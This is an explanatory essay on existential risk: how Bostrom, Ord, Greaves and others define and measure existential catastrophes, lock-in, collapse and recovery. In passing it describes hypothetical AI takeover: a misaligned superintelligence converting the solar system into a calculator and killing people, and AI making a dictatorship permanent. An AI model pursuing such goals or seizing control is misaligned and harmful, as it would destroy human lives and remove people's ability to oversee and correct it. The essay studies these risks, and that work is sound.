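# Existential risk and the long-run future: AI takeover, extinction, lost potential and locked-in values

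## What existential risk researchers mean by a catastrophe, and how long the future could be

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value the future could have had. Human extinction is the obvious example, but a tyranny that humanity survives under and can never overthrow would also count. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. These risks include asteroids, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, and researchers draw on philosophy, biology, earth science, economics and computer science to study them.

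The term "existential risk" in this sense goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) graded dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly they hurt each one. Car theft is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal because it annihilates a people or cripples it for good. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

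That is a very high bar. In Bostrom's view, a world war with conventional weapons, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would fall short of it, because humanity could eventually recover. He calls such disasters "endurable", but adds that this does not mean acceptable. Whether something counts as a risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because nobody could rule the disaster out beforehand.

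Bostrom reworded the definition for a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The research group Convergence Analysis includes both versions in its guide to the vocabulary, *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. The newer one covers "premature extinction" and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of "potential for desirable future development". The important additions are "premature" and "desirable". A long, wealthy and technologically advanced future full of misery would not be desirable, so survival and growth are not enough to avoid a catastrophe. "Potential" means roughly what humanity or its successors could still achieve, though philosophers dispute the exact meaning and some prefer to speak of expected value.

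Toby Ord (2020) gives a shorter definition in *The Precipice*, where existential risks threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The destruction need not be total, but most of the potential has to be gone, with very little remaining. Ord deliberately leaves the exact threshold vague. Convergence Analysis would add "the vast majority" to the definition and use another term for smaller permanent losses. Under that definition, an event that destroyed a third of the future's value would not be an existential catastrophe, even though the loss might exceed all the harm in history so far.

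### Whose extinction, and when

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) first tries simply defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction, and finds this too narrow and wrong about timing.

Humanity will eventually die out, if only because the universe will run down to a state in which nothing can live. A civilisation that lasted as long as thermodynamics allowed would not have missed out on any future it could have had. Only earlier extinction is a catastrophe in a sense that could guide decisions, which is why the definition of existential risk refers to "premature" extinction. Bostrom made the same exception in 2002 for a civilisation that exhausts its usable matter and energy, and thought this might be the best ending anyone can hope for.

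Another problem is the focus on *Homo sapiens*. People's descendants could evolve into a new species without anything having gone wrong. Greaves applies the same reasoning to successors that humans build, including artificial ones, provided they have the two traits she thinks make humans special, intelligence and sentience (the capacity to have experiences that go well or badly). Ord reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, in a passage that appears in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. As far as anyone knows, only humans respond to moral reasons and can decide to do what is best. Ord counts any new moral agents that humans give rise to as part of "humanity".

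Greaves settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" as the best definition that mentions only extinction. "Earth-originating" is better than "on Earth" because this life could survive in a thriving settlement on another planet. The term also excludes unrelated aliens, whose existence elsewhere would not make up for the loss. However, if humans died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth long afterwards, that species would also be Earth-originating, though hardly a continuation of humanity. Convergence Analysis therefore prefers to refer to humanity or its "descendants".

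Including successors has an awkward consequence for AI. A machine that killed every human being would itself be intelligent and from Earth, so whether the killing was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the machine was like and what it did next. Greaves accepts this, and notes that even a machine without feelings might not bring about an existential catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. The death of everyone alive is plainly a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but the technical term concerns how much of the future's value is lost.

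### Two ways of sorting catastrophes

Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, the state in which nearly every technology that can be invented has been invented. It has four classes:

- Extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity. A terrorist releases an engineered virus that spreads silently for months and then kills everyone.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation collapses, and the survivors cannot rebuild because earlier generations used up the coal, oil and ore that were easy to get at.
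- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. A small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals, and shapes the world to its own taste for good.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and ruins them later. Settlers race one another across space until only those who spend everything on further expansion remain.

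The 2002 paper made a similar division into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, but these match the 2013 list only loosely. For example, a bang had to be relatively sudden, while the 2013 list also covers slow extinction.

The flawed-realisation example depends on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual and strategic tasks. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. It need not be malicious. In Bostrom's 2002 example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing that person in the process. Ord said in an interview with Andy Fitch that the aim of alignment is to give AI systems goals such that "in building their ideal world, they build ours too". Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence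 as a bang, because it might wipe out humanity, and also as a shriek, because it might take over and run the world according to a faulty plan.

In *The Precipice*, Ord divides catastrophes into three classes according to which features of the future become permanent. The first is extinction, a world without humans, which could result from an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. The second is unrecoverable collapse, a world without civilisation. Ord's example in the interview with Fitch is a ruined environment in which the survivors live as foragers forever. The third is unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form, such as a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. People might even create a dystopia willingly. In one of Ord's examples, a society deliberately replaces humans with machines incapable of feeling and never realises what it has lost.

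The two lists are easier to compare using a simpler division into extinction, permanently reduced potential, and lock-in of bad values. Lock-in is a point after which some feature of the world has a much narrower range of likely long-run outcomes.

| Kind of loss | Bostrom's classes (2013) | Ord's classes (2020) | Where it overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Extinction; subsequent ruination, if a mature civilisation dies out | Extinction | Ends all potential, so it is also the extreme case of curtailment |
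| Permanent curtailment of potential | Permanent stagnation; flawed realisation; subsequent ruination | Unrecoverable collapse; unrecoverable dystopia | Includes every lasting tyranny, but also foragers whose values are fine and who simply cannot rebuild |
| Lock-in of bad values | Flawed realisation; permanent stagnation, if the regime halts technology | Unrecoverable dystopia | Also a curtailment, and may end in extinction |

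A locked-in tyranny belongs in both of the bottom two rows, because it is governed by bad values and, as a result, people never achieve most of what they could have. Its place in Bostrom's scheme depends on whether the regime lets technology advance, which its subjects might care little about.

A comfortable world that permanently gives up new technology is harder to classify. Ord counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, where nobody suffers at the time but the long-run damage may be severe. Bostrom can classify this as permanent stagnation, but Ord's scheme can only classify it as a dystopia, a term that poorly describes a pleasant world.

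One class of catastrophe can also lead to another. Ord accepts that every dystopia must eventually end, and thinks extinction or collapse is more likely to follow than recovery. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* uses this point to help argue that "unrecoverable" and "permanent" states are superfluous concepts. The argument has some force, because if dystopias always end, much of the harm lies in the worse prospects afterwards. But a dystopia that lasts a million years is still far worse than one that lasts a decade, and researchers need terms that distinguish them.

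Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

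A singleton can be good or bad. Bostrom says a good one could end arms races, but he worries that relying on a single power leaves no alternative if it goes wrong. When one state among many goes wrong, rivals can overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, and better-run countries nearby can inspire reform. A bad singleton faces none of these checks, and Bostrom thinks it might be stable forever if it had good enough surveillance and other security technology.

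### How long and how large

How bad a catastrophe would be depends on what would have happened otherwise, and humanity's future could be very long. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter on how the value of civilisation changes over time, puts the age of the human species at about 300,000 years. A typical species lasts roughly a million years, though horseshoe crabs have survived unaltered for hundreds of millions. Earth will remain habitable for roughly a billion more years, over three thousand times as long as humans have existed.

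Humanity could also outlast Earth. By Ord's figures, descendants who moved to newer or longer-lived stars could survive at least a thousand times longer than they could on Earth, for a total of around a trillion years. The Milky Way contains more than 100 billion planets, so a future civilisation could also be vastly larger than today's, though that count doesn't show how many of the planets are habitable. Ord acknowledges that people disagree about whether a bigger civilisation is a better one.

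Ord's 2020 book gives slightly different figures, with 200,000 years behind us and "hundreds of millions" ahead on Earth. The difference hardly matters, because the argument requires only that the future could be far longer than the past, and both sets of figures support that. The figures for the future are upper limits rather than forecasts. Even if the astronomical limit is a billion years away, humanity could die out long before then, and the probability of that must be estimated separately.

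### One event, or a course

People usually imagine an existential catastrophe as sudden. The typical examples Convergence Analysis gives are a misaligned AI that turns on people, a bioengineered pandemic, and a nuclear war followed by nuclear winter. Each has a fairly clear beginning, and people would notice the destruction as it happened.

The definitions don't require a catastrophe to be sudden or widely recognised when it happens. Ord dates a slow catastrophe by its point of no return, which can come long before the damage. For example, actions today might all but guarantee a climate disaster that later generations suffer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a world that goes badly wrong with no single point at which people agree that it has. He did not use the term "existential catastrophe", but Convergence Analysis thinks his scenario would count as one, and that seems right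 under Ord's definition.

This leaves two different pictures of where the main danger lies. In the first, the danger is a single event, the arrival of a misaligned superintelligence. Humanity then has one very hard test ahead, and if it passed, it could reasonably hope for some of the enormous spans of time described above. In the second, civilisation is already on a course that loses most of the future's value without any such event. Competition might wear away what people care about, or people might hand over one decision after another to machines until they had no say left. AI that did exactly what its users wanted could keep such a world on the same course, and perhaps move it along faster.

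## How the loss of a future's value is defined and measured

To compare one terrible event with a bad course, it helps to have a single measure of what each would cost. Ord builds one from a graph. Time runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve at any moment is the value humanity achieves per year. The curve is humanity's trajectory, and the area under it, from now until humanity's end, is the value of the whole future. That area equals the average height times the length:

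V = v̄ × T

Here V is the total value, v̄ the average value per year and T the number of years humanity has left. At the same average, a future that lasts a thousand times longer is a thousand times better.

The whole future is worth (v̄ ÷ v(0)) × (T ÷ 100) times as much as the next hundred years, where v̄ is the future's average value per year, v(0) is the value per year today, and T is the future's length in years. Ord thinks each ratio could be a billion or more, which would make the whole future worth over a billion billion times as much as this century. His case for caring about the long run doesn't depend on that product, since duration alone is enough.

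The quantity on the vertical axis depends on one's theory of value. A classical utilitarian would plot happiness minus suffering, and others could add knowledge, art or equality. But the graph requires that value can be roughly added up and that each part of it belongs to a particular time. This rules out some theories, such as the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. The graph also leaves out moral considerations other than value, such as rules that nobody may break whatever the benefits.

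Economists usually give benefits less weight the later they arrive. Some of their reasons concern money, which does less good for the richer people of the future, so those reasons don't apply to a curve that measures value directly. Ord also rejects the idea that people's wellbeing matters less because they live later. With ordinary discounting, everything beyond the next century usually adds up to little, so losing a billion years would look barely worse than losing a few hundred.

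Animals fit awkwardly into this measure. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, an online discussion of Ord's chapter, a reader asked why the curve follows humanity when all sentient beings matter. Ord replied that he wants animal wellbeing to count in moral choices, and that the curve could include humanity's effects on other creatures. The curve might then not drop to zero when humans die out, because those effects would continue. He prefers to keep the analysis simple. That seems reasonable for comparing human futures, but less so for anyone who thinks most of the value at stake lies in other species.

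### Four ways to change the curve

Ord describes four idealised changes. Real policies are messier, but one can calculate the value of these simple versions without knowing the shape of the curve.

In an advancement, humanity reaches every later stage d years sooner, so the curve shifts left. If humanity's end date stays the same, the future loses d years at today's level and gains d years at the final level, v(T). In a speed-up, progress runs faster by a factor k from now on. With k at 1.01, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount g at every moment, as when someone saves an irreplaceable work of art that would otherwise be lost forever. An enhancement multiplies the height of the curve by k at every moment, as better moral values might if they guided civilisation permanently.

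| Change | New value per year at time t | Value added | Grows with duration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, same end date | v(t + d) | about (v(T) − v(0)) × d | No |
| Advancement, earlier end | v(t + d) | about −v(0) × d | No |
| Speed-up, same end date | v(kt) | about (v(T) − v̄) × (1 − 1/k) × T | Yes |
| Speed-up, earlier end | v(kt) | −v̄ × (1 − 1/k) × T | Yes, but as a loss |
| Gain | v(t) + g | g × T | Yes |
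| Enhancement | k × v(t) | (k − 1) × v̄ × T | Yes |

Suppose humanity achieves 1 unit of value per year today, will soon reach 10 units per year, and will stay there for a million years. That future is worth about 10 million units. A one-year advancement with a fixed end date adds 9 units. An enhancement of 0.1% adds 10,000 units, and so does a gain of 0.01 units per year. If the future lasts a billion years instead, the enhancement and the gain each add 10 million units, while the advancement still adds 9. A speed-up adds almost nothing in either case, because the final level is about the same as the average.

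The date of humanity's end matters so much because faster progress could bring it closer. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives the example of a technology that inevitably causes extinction soon after it is discovered. If people reach every discovery a year earlier, they also die a year earlier, so the only effect is to skip a year at today's level. Ord notes that the advancement could still be worthwhile if it also skips a year's worth of danger.

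Lowering existential risk is one of the changes whose value grows with the length of the future. Ord treats the value left after an existential catastrophe as roughly zero, so raising the chance of getting through a near-term danger from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%. Mathematically, this is the same as an enhancement. In a future of a million years, a one-year advancement is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve, since advancing all progress by a year might take the equivalent of everyone alive working for a year.

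Any of these changes makes a lasting difference only if it wouldn't have happened anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only brought it forward. The same applies to a scientific discovery that someone else would have made ten years later. Existential catastrophes meet this condition more easily because they are, by definition, irreversible or nearly so. Better values meet it only if something later fixes civilisation's values in place, so the case for improving them depends heavily on the possibility of lock-in.

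### From value lost to expected value lost

Ord's curve measures the size of a loss but doesn't define when a loss is an existential catastrophe. Greaves considers four kinds of rule for this. The first counts only premature extinction, which leaves out futures that are nearly as bad. Climate change, for example, could permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. Greaves therefore defines an existential catastrophe as anything nearly as bad as extinction, or worse.

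The yardstick works only if extinction is extremely bad, and not everyone agrees. Some philosophers care about making people's lives better but see no loss when possible people never exist. Others give suffering far more weight than happiness, or think humans do other species more harm than good. Greaves sets these views aside for simplicity. People who hold them would need a different yardstick, though she expects many to want a term that covers a permanent global tyranny.

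Her second kind of rule is based on the value actually lost. An event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning the value that would be lost if everyone died painlessly today. This rule is simple, but nobody could apply it with confidence when the event happened. A dictatorship that seemed certain to last forever might fall after ten years, in which case its rise would never have been an existential catastrophe.

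Trivial acts could also count as catastrophes. Helping someone across the road changes whom they meet and eventually which people are born, and one of those people might found a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help a catastrophe, but sees no practical harm in it, since refusing to help was just as likely to lead to tyranny. Counting only the harm within the event itself, as people do with the deaths in a tsunami, would exclude such cases. But it would also exclude extinction, the clearest example, because most of the harm from extinction is the loss of the centuries that would have followed.

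A third approach uses expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In a short report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, suggested defining an existential catastrophe as an event that loses a large fraction of expected value. Greaves develops this into a test:

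EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X))

EV is the expected value of the future before event C. EV(C) is what it would be if C happened, and EV(X) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if it would destroy more than a large fraction, α, of the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy.

Greaves says α could be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. Ord seems to lean towards 90%, since he says in a footnote that at most about a tenth of the original value could remain after an existential catastrophe. In an online exchange about a survey of researchers, *How likely do you think it is…*, one participant took the term to mean a loss of about 90% or more. The person running the survey reportedly used a threshold of 10%, and found it odd to exclude a future that had lost 40% of its value. Two people could give very different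 probabilities of existential catastrophe just because they chose different values of α.

### Bad news and bad events

The test also depends on what it means to say that the future would be worse "if C happened". Greaves illustrates this with a case she calls Secret lock-in. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everyone. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the dictatorship permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Would it be an existential catastrophe if the public found out?

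Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and extinction 0. The public thinks there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, which would make the future worth 0, and a 90% chance that people will recover and have a future worth 80. The expected value is therefore 72. Once people see proof of the lock-in, it falls to 0. If the test simply compares their expectations before and after the news, it attributes the whole loss of 72 to the discovery, even though the discovery did not change the regime.

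Greaves prefers to say that the catastrophe happened when the regime took over, and that the discovery is only evidence of it. To get this result, she asks what the discovery would cause. Finding a document about the lock-in can't make the regime permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 10% and the expected value stays at 72. Some of the imagined worlds now contain convincing documents that are false, which is odd but harmless. Philosophers call this way of shifting probabilities counterfactual imaging. Causal decision theorists use it similarly, to separate what an action causes from what it only indicates.

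Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the problem by using objective probabilities, which don't change when people learn something. On this approach, the chance of recovery was already near zero before anyone found the document. Greaves takes the idea seriously, because there seems to be a real sense in which the Cuban Missile Crisis carried a substantial chance of nuclear war, regardless of the physics of individual particles. President Kennedy put that chance at between one in three and even. However, the chances depend on the level of description, and it's hard to say why politics should be the right level rather than psychology or biology. Greaves mildly prefers probabilities based on the available evidence.

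Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. Otherwise, an enormous but brief disaster could qualify. In one deliberately unrealistic example, a sadist creates and tortures more people this century than anyone expects to live after 2200. The sadist then dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal. The harm could be as great as the loss from extinction, but the long-run future is intact. Greaves would exclude such cases to focus on the dangers that worry researchers.

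### Potential and the narrow escape hatch

Most writers follow Bostrom and Ord in speaking of lost potential, the fourth of Greaves's approaches. One natural reading is that humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible. If this reading is taken literally, potential may never fall, because even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom.

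A more realistic objection to defining "potential" as the value of the best possible future comes from a case called Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. Suppose the future was worth 80 in expectation before the takeover, would be worth 80 again after an escape, and is worth nothing if the regime survives. The expected value has fallen from 80 to 0.8, a loss of 99%. The best possible future is still worth 100, because people could escape and then do everything right, so on this definition no potential has been lost. But it would be absurd to deny that the takeover was a catastrophe just because people might escape, so the definition fails.

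"Potential" would exclude many of the cases it is supposed to cover if it were instead defined as the future's expected value assuming humanity follows the best available course. A lasting dictatorship, for example, is terrible precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow that course. Greaves concludes that the sensible reading of "potential" is simply expected value, and that saying "expected value" would be clearer.

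Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss a similar dictatorship and count two catastrophes if the escape hatch later closes. With the numbers above, the takeover removes 79.2 points and the closing of the hatch removes only 0.8, but that 0.8 is everything people had left. The closing counts as a second catastrophe because losses are measured as fractions of the value that remains, which makes some sense from the point of view of people living under the regime. Over the whole of history, though, the takeover still accounts for nearly all the damage.

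In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one commenter doubted that losing a small chance of an enormously valuable future deserves the word "catastrophe". A reply pointed out that Bostrom's argument has this structure, since humanity may have only a small chance of settling the galaxy, yet most of the expected value could come from doing so. The reply seems right about the definition, but the doubt is fair. If most of the expected value comes from one unlikely future, losing that future could count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people go on living well.

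### The baseline problem

The same arithmetic creates a problem for anyone who thinks the main danger is civilisation's present course. Suppose an optimist expects a future worth 80 on the scale from 0 to 100. A pessimist sees a 96% chance of a stable but mediocre future worth 5 and a 4% chance of a future worth 80, which gives an expected value of only 8. Now suppose that some event permanently locks civilisation into the mediocre future.

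| | Expected before | Lost to the mediocre future | Lost to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80 | 75, or 94% | 80, or 100% |
| Pessimist | 8 | 3, or 37.5% | 8, or 100% |

The optimist calls this an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds and the pessimist at neither, even though they agree on how good the mediocre future is and differ only in what they expected beforehand. Both call extinction an existential catastrophe.

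So the more confident someone is that civilisation is heading for a poor future, the harder it is for that future's arrival to count as a catastrophe. Greaves discusses a related puzzle about catastrophes that have already happened. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone knows it, people's expectations in 2023 already include it, so the takeover no longer lowers them. One answer is to use the expectations people had before 2010, but this doesn't help with a bad default course, because there may never have been an earlier time when the evidence supported a better forecast.

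Another option is to measure the loss against the best future humanity could reach, which is how Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom's definition. The mediocre future then loses 95 points out of 100 whatever anyone expected, so the optimist and the pessimist can agree that something has gone terribly wrong. But this baseline has the same escape hatch, since a tiny chance of the best future keeps the best case at 100 and no loss is counted. It seems wiser to report two numbers, how much value a course would leave and how much people expected without it, than to use the word "catastrophe" for both.

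Tests that look for a single large loss also have trouble with slow decline. Suppose civilisation makes a hundred avoidable mistakes, each of which removes 3% of the remaining expected value. By the end it has lost about 95%, though no single mistake comes near a threshold of 50%. Greaves's version of the test with objective chances handles this better, because it compares expected value at the start and end of a period rather than across a single event. But if the decline was nearly certain from the beginning, the expected value was low all along, so there is no large drop.

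Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the opposite of an existential catastrophe an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before. Existential hope is the chance of such an event. The word "eucatastrophe" comes from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life may have been an existential eucatastrophe, and escaping the dictatorship that left only a small chance of escape would be another. Greaves counts an event as one only if the increase is at least comparable to the future's whole existing expected value. The optimist can't hope for that, because a rise from 80 to the maximum of 100 is only 25%. For the pessimist, a move from 8 to 80 would multiply the expected value by ten.

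For the pessimist, continuing on the default course may not be a catastrophe, but leaving it would be a eucatastrophe, and people could have as strong a reason to work for that as to prevent a catastrophe. Greaves observes that describing the stakes as a catastrophe or as a eucatastrophe is often equivalent, since raising the chance of a very good outcome also lowers the chance of missing it. The exception is when the thing to avoid is an absence. Although founding the first self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth would be an event, never founding one has no date and is hard to call a catastrophe. The same is true of a civilisation never becoming much better.

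### Duration and quality

The philosopher William MacAskill objects that the term "existential risk" mixes two ways of affecting the future. In the comment that opened *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, he points to the formula V = v̄ × T, where V is the future's total value, v̄ is its average value per year and T is its length in years. People can try to make the future longer, by ensuring that civilisation survives, or make its average year better. Someone might reasonably care far more about one than the other, because a longer future is worse if the future is bad on balance, while survival is nearly all that matters if almost every surviving civilisation would come close to the best possible value.

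MacAskill also thinks that duration is plausibly close to all or nothing, with humanity either dying out within a thousand years or surviving for billions, while average value could fall anywhere between the best and worst possible. Looking only for drastic changes therefore makes sense for duration, but for average value it means ignoring many moderate improvements and losses.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) turns the objection into a formula. The value of an action, compared with doing nothing useful, is

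(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

where P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if there is none, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for doing nothing and taking the action. The first part is the value of making catastrophe less likely. The second is the value of making the future better if no catastrophe occurs.

In the paper's example, governments consider forming a strong world government because terrorists could soon have weapons capable of killing everyone. This government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian rule and loss of diversity would make the future 5% worse at all times. If the future without a world government is worth 100, the plan gains 1 point from lower risk and loses 5 from lower quality, for a net loss of 4. Someone following Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance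 of avoiding existential catastrophe, would still choose the plan, because a 5% loss is much too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

The numbers are invented, and a world government might reduce the future's value by far less than 5%, or might increase it. But the formula is sound, and it weakens the case for treating existential risk as the only thing that matters in the long run. How much it weakens the case depends on whether moderate changes in the future's quality can last as long as extinction.

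### Whose values set the scale

All of these measures require someone to decide what counts as value. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the field has mostly used the values of a small group. They call its dominant outlook the "Techno-Utopian Approach" and trace it to transhumanism, which favours moving beyond human biology; total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of wellbeing; and strong longtermism, which gives priority to effects on the far future. They doubt that most people share this combination. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism.

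Cremer and Kemp's best example is a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this world in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war, and many people would find that hard to accept. In one respect, they prefer Bostrom's openness about technology to vaguer talk of "potential", because readers can at least see which values they are being asked to accept.

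They also find Ord's plan circular. Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level before holding a "Long Reflection" about what its potential is. But people can't tell which risks threaten their potential until they have some idea of what it is. Extinction and nuclear winter are easy cases, because almost everyone wants to avoid them. Slowing down technology is a harder case, because some people see it as a threat to humanity's potential and others see it as protection.

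Cremer and Kemp propose that scientists and ethicists take on separate questions. Scientists would study what could cause extinction or a global catastrophe and how likely it is, while ethicists would study how bad extinction is and which kinds of society are worth having. They add that the present definitions are too vague for a replicable risk assessment, because nobody has settled how large a loss must be, how likely it must be that the loss is permanent, or how likely the event itself must be before it counts as an existential risk.

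Cotton-Barratt and Ord would say that their definition leaves the choice of values open, since "value" means whatever people care about. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* suggested that, under this definition, proof against Christianity would be an existential catastrophe for Christians. One reply accepted that it might be, and another explained that the definition makes value subjective on purpose. The definition doesn't commit anyone to techno-utopian values, but it also can't be used to decide which dangers a government should pay to prevent.

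Greaves offers a partial answer when she considers purely descriptive definitions, which avoid words such as "good" or "value". Cotton-Barratt and Ord had suggested to her that these might suit scientific settings, where people discourage explicit value judgments. Greaves isn't convinced that the general term needs such a definition, and notes that the only purely descriptive one in use, extinction, covers too little. She would keep the general term evaluative and have researchers use it to identify specific events, such as an AI-enabled lock-in, that they could then study in more neutral terms.

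This is close to the separation that Cremer and Kemp want. Researchers can estimate the chance that a regime with advanced AI would last a thousand years without agreeing on how bad it would be. Their values still affect which regimes they study and how they rank the results against the risk of an asteroid. Cremer and Kemp are right that these choices should not belong to a few philosophers and donors. People with very different values can often agree on how to rank extinction, but they may not even agree that a peaceful world that gives up new technology is something to prevent.

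## Extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent stagnation

Leaving AI aside, human extinction would be surprisingly hard to bring about. A disaster would have to kill people on an enormous scale everywhere, including on remote islands and in the Arctic, and overcome every protective measure, from quarantine to stored food. Any survivors would have to be too few or too scattered to raise another generation.

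A disaster could kill nearly everyone without causing human extinction. One that killed 99.99% of today's eight billion people would leave about 800,000. By comparison, Klotz (2026) estimates in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that the whole human population 70,000 years ago was perhaps a few hundred thousand. If the surviving population grew by only 0.1% a year, it would reach eight billion again in a little over 9,000 years. The survivors might still die out if they lived in scattered groups too small to last, or if whatever killed everyone else was still around.

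Natural disasters are unlikely to cause human extinction. Humans have lasted about 3,000 centuries, and if nature had carried even a 0.1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been only about 5%. This argument is a little too reassuring, because nobody would be around to make it if humans had died out. It also doesn't apply to weapons invented in the last hundred years.

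In a nuclear war, burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but about three billion people would survive, and the sky would eventually clear. Climate change is slower and more uneven. It could make parts of the tropics unbearable, but cooler land would remain, and people would have decades to move and change their crops.

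A natural disease that kills quickly tends to die out before it reaches everyone, and isolated communities can cut off contact with outsiders. Someone designing a disease could work around these limits, perhaps by giving it a long period without symptoms or by releasing several diseases at once. That makes engineered pandemics the most worrying route to extinction that doesn't involve AI.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, but only about a 0.07% chance that they would cause extinction. The median expert gave 8% and 0.55%. For engineered diseases, the superforecasters'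 medians were 0.8% and 0.01%, and the experts' were 3% and 1%. Roughly, dividing these medians suggests that the experts expected about one in three catastrophes from engineered diseases to cause extinction, and the superforecasters about one in eighty. No such disaster has happened, so there is no track record to show which group is more accurate.

### Collapse and recovery

Most disasters would leave survivors, so the long-run outcome depends largely on what they could rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a collapse as a large and lasting decline in the capacities that sustain global civilisation, such as its technology, economy and institutions. Such a decline could last for centuries and still end in recovery. Anyone who predicts an unrecoverable collapse therefore has to explain why survivors could never rebuild, which is much harder than explaining why they would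 struggle.

Bostrom said in a 2023 interview with UnHerd that even if today's civilisation collapsed completely, another might rise hundreds or thousands of years later.

To rebuild, survivors would need to be numerous enough to specialise, since a few hundred people can farm but can't also run a steelworks. They would need seeds that grow without modern fertiliser and pesticides. They would also need to recover old knowledge, and libraries would help, though much practical skill has never been written down.

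The usual reason for thinking a collapse might be permanent, as in Bostrom's example, is that the easily reached fuel and ore are gone. But ruined cities would be full of refined metal, and survivors could get some energy from wood, rivers, wind and whatever coal was left near the surface. Rebuilding would probably be slower, but it's hard to show that people couldn't do it given hundreds of thousands of years. Farming was invented repeatedly, which is encouraging, but industry began only once, and it spread before anyone could see whether it would have started elsewhere.

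In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis simulated a thousand years of collapse and recovery in ten possible futures, taken from the similarly titled *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024). Each simulated civilisation begins with a stock of resources and uses up a fixed amount every year while its technology improves. When the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, the civilisation collapses and loses part of its technology. After a dormant period, a fraction of the original stock returns and growth resumes. Depending on the scenario, civilisation was active for between 38% and 100% of the thousand years.

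One scenario, Living with the Land, describes a society of subsistence farmers with simple tools. It starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It then lies dormant for 100 years, while a tenth of the original stock returns, enough for 24 more years. If this cycle of dormancy and recovery repeats until year 1,000, the society is active for 384 years, or 38% of the time. Halving the rate of use would raise that share to 62%, and doubling the proportion of resources that returns would raise it to 48%. Blanco and colleagues found that these two factors consistently mattered most across the scenarios.

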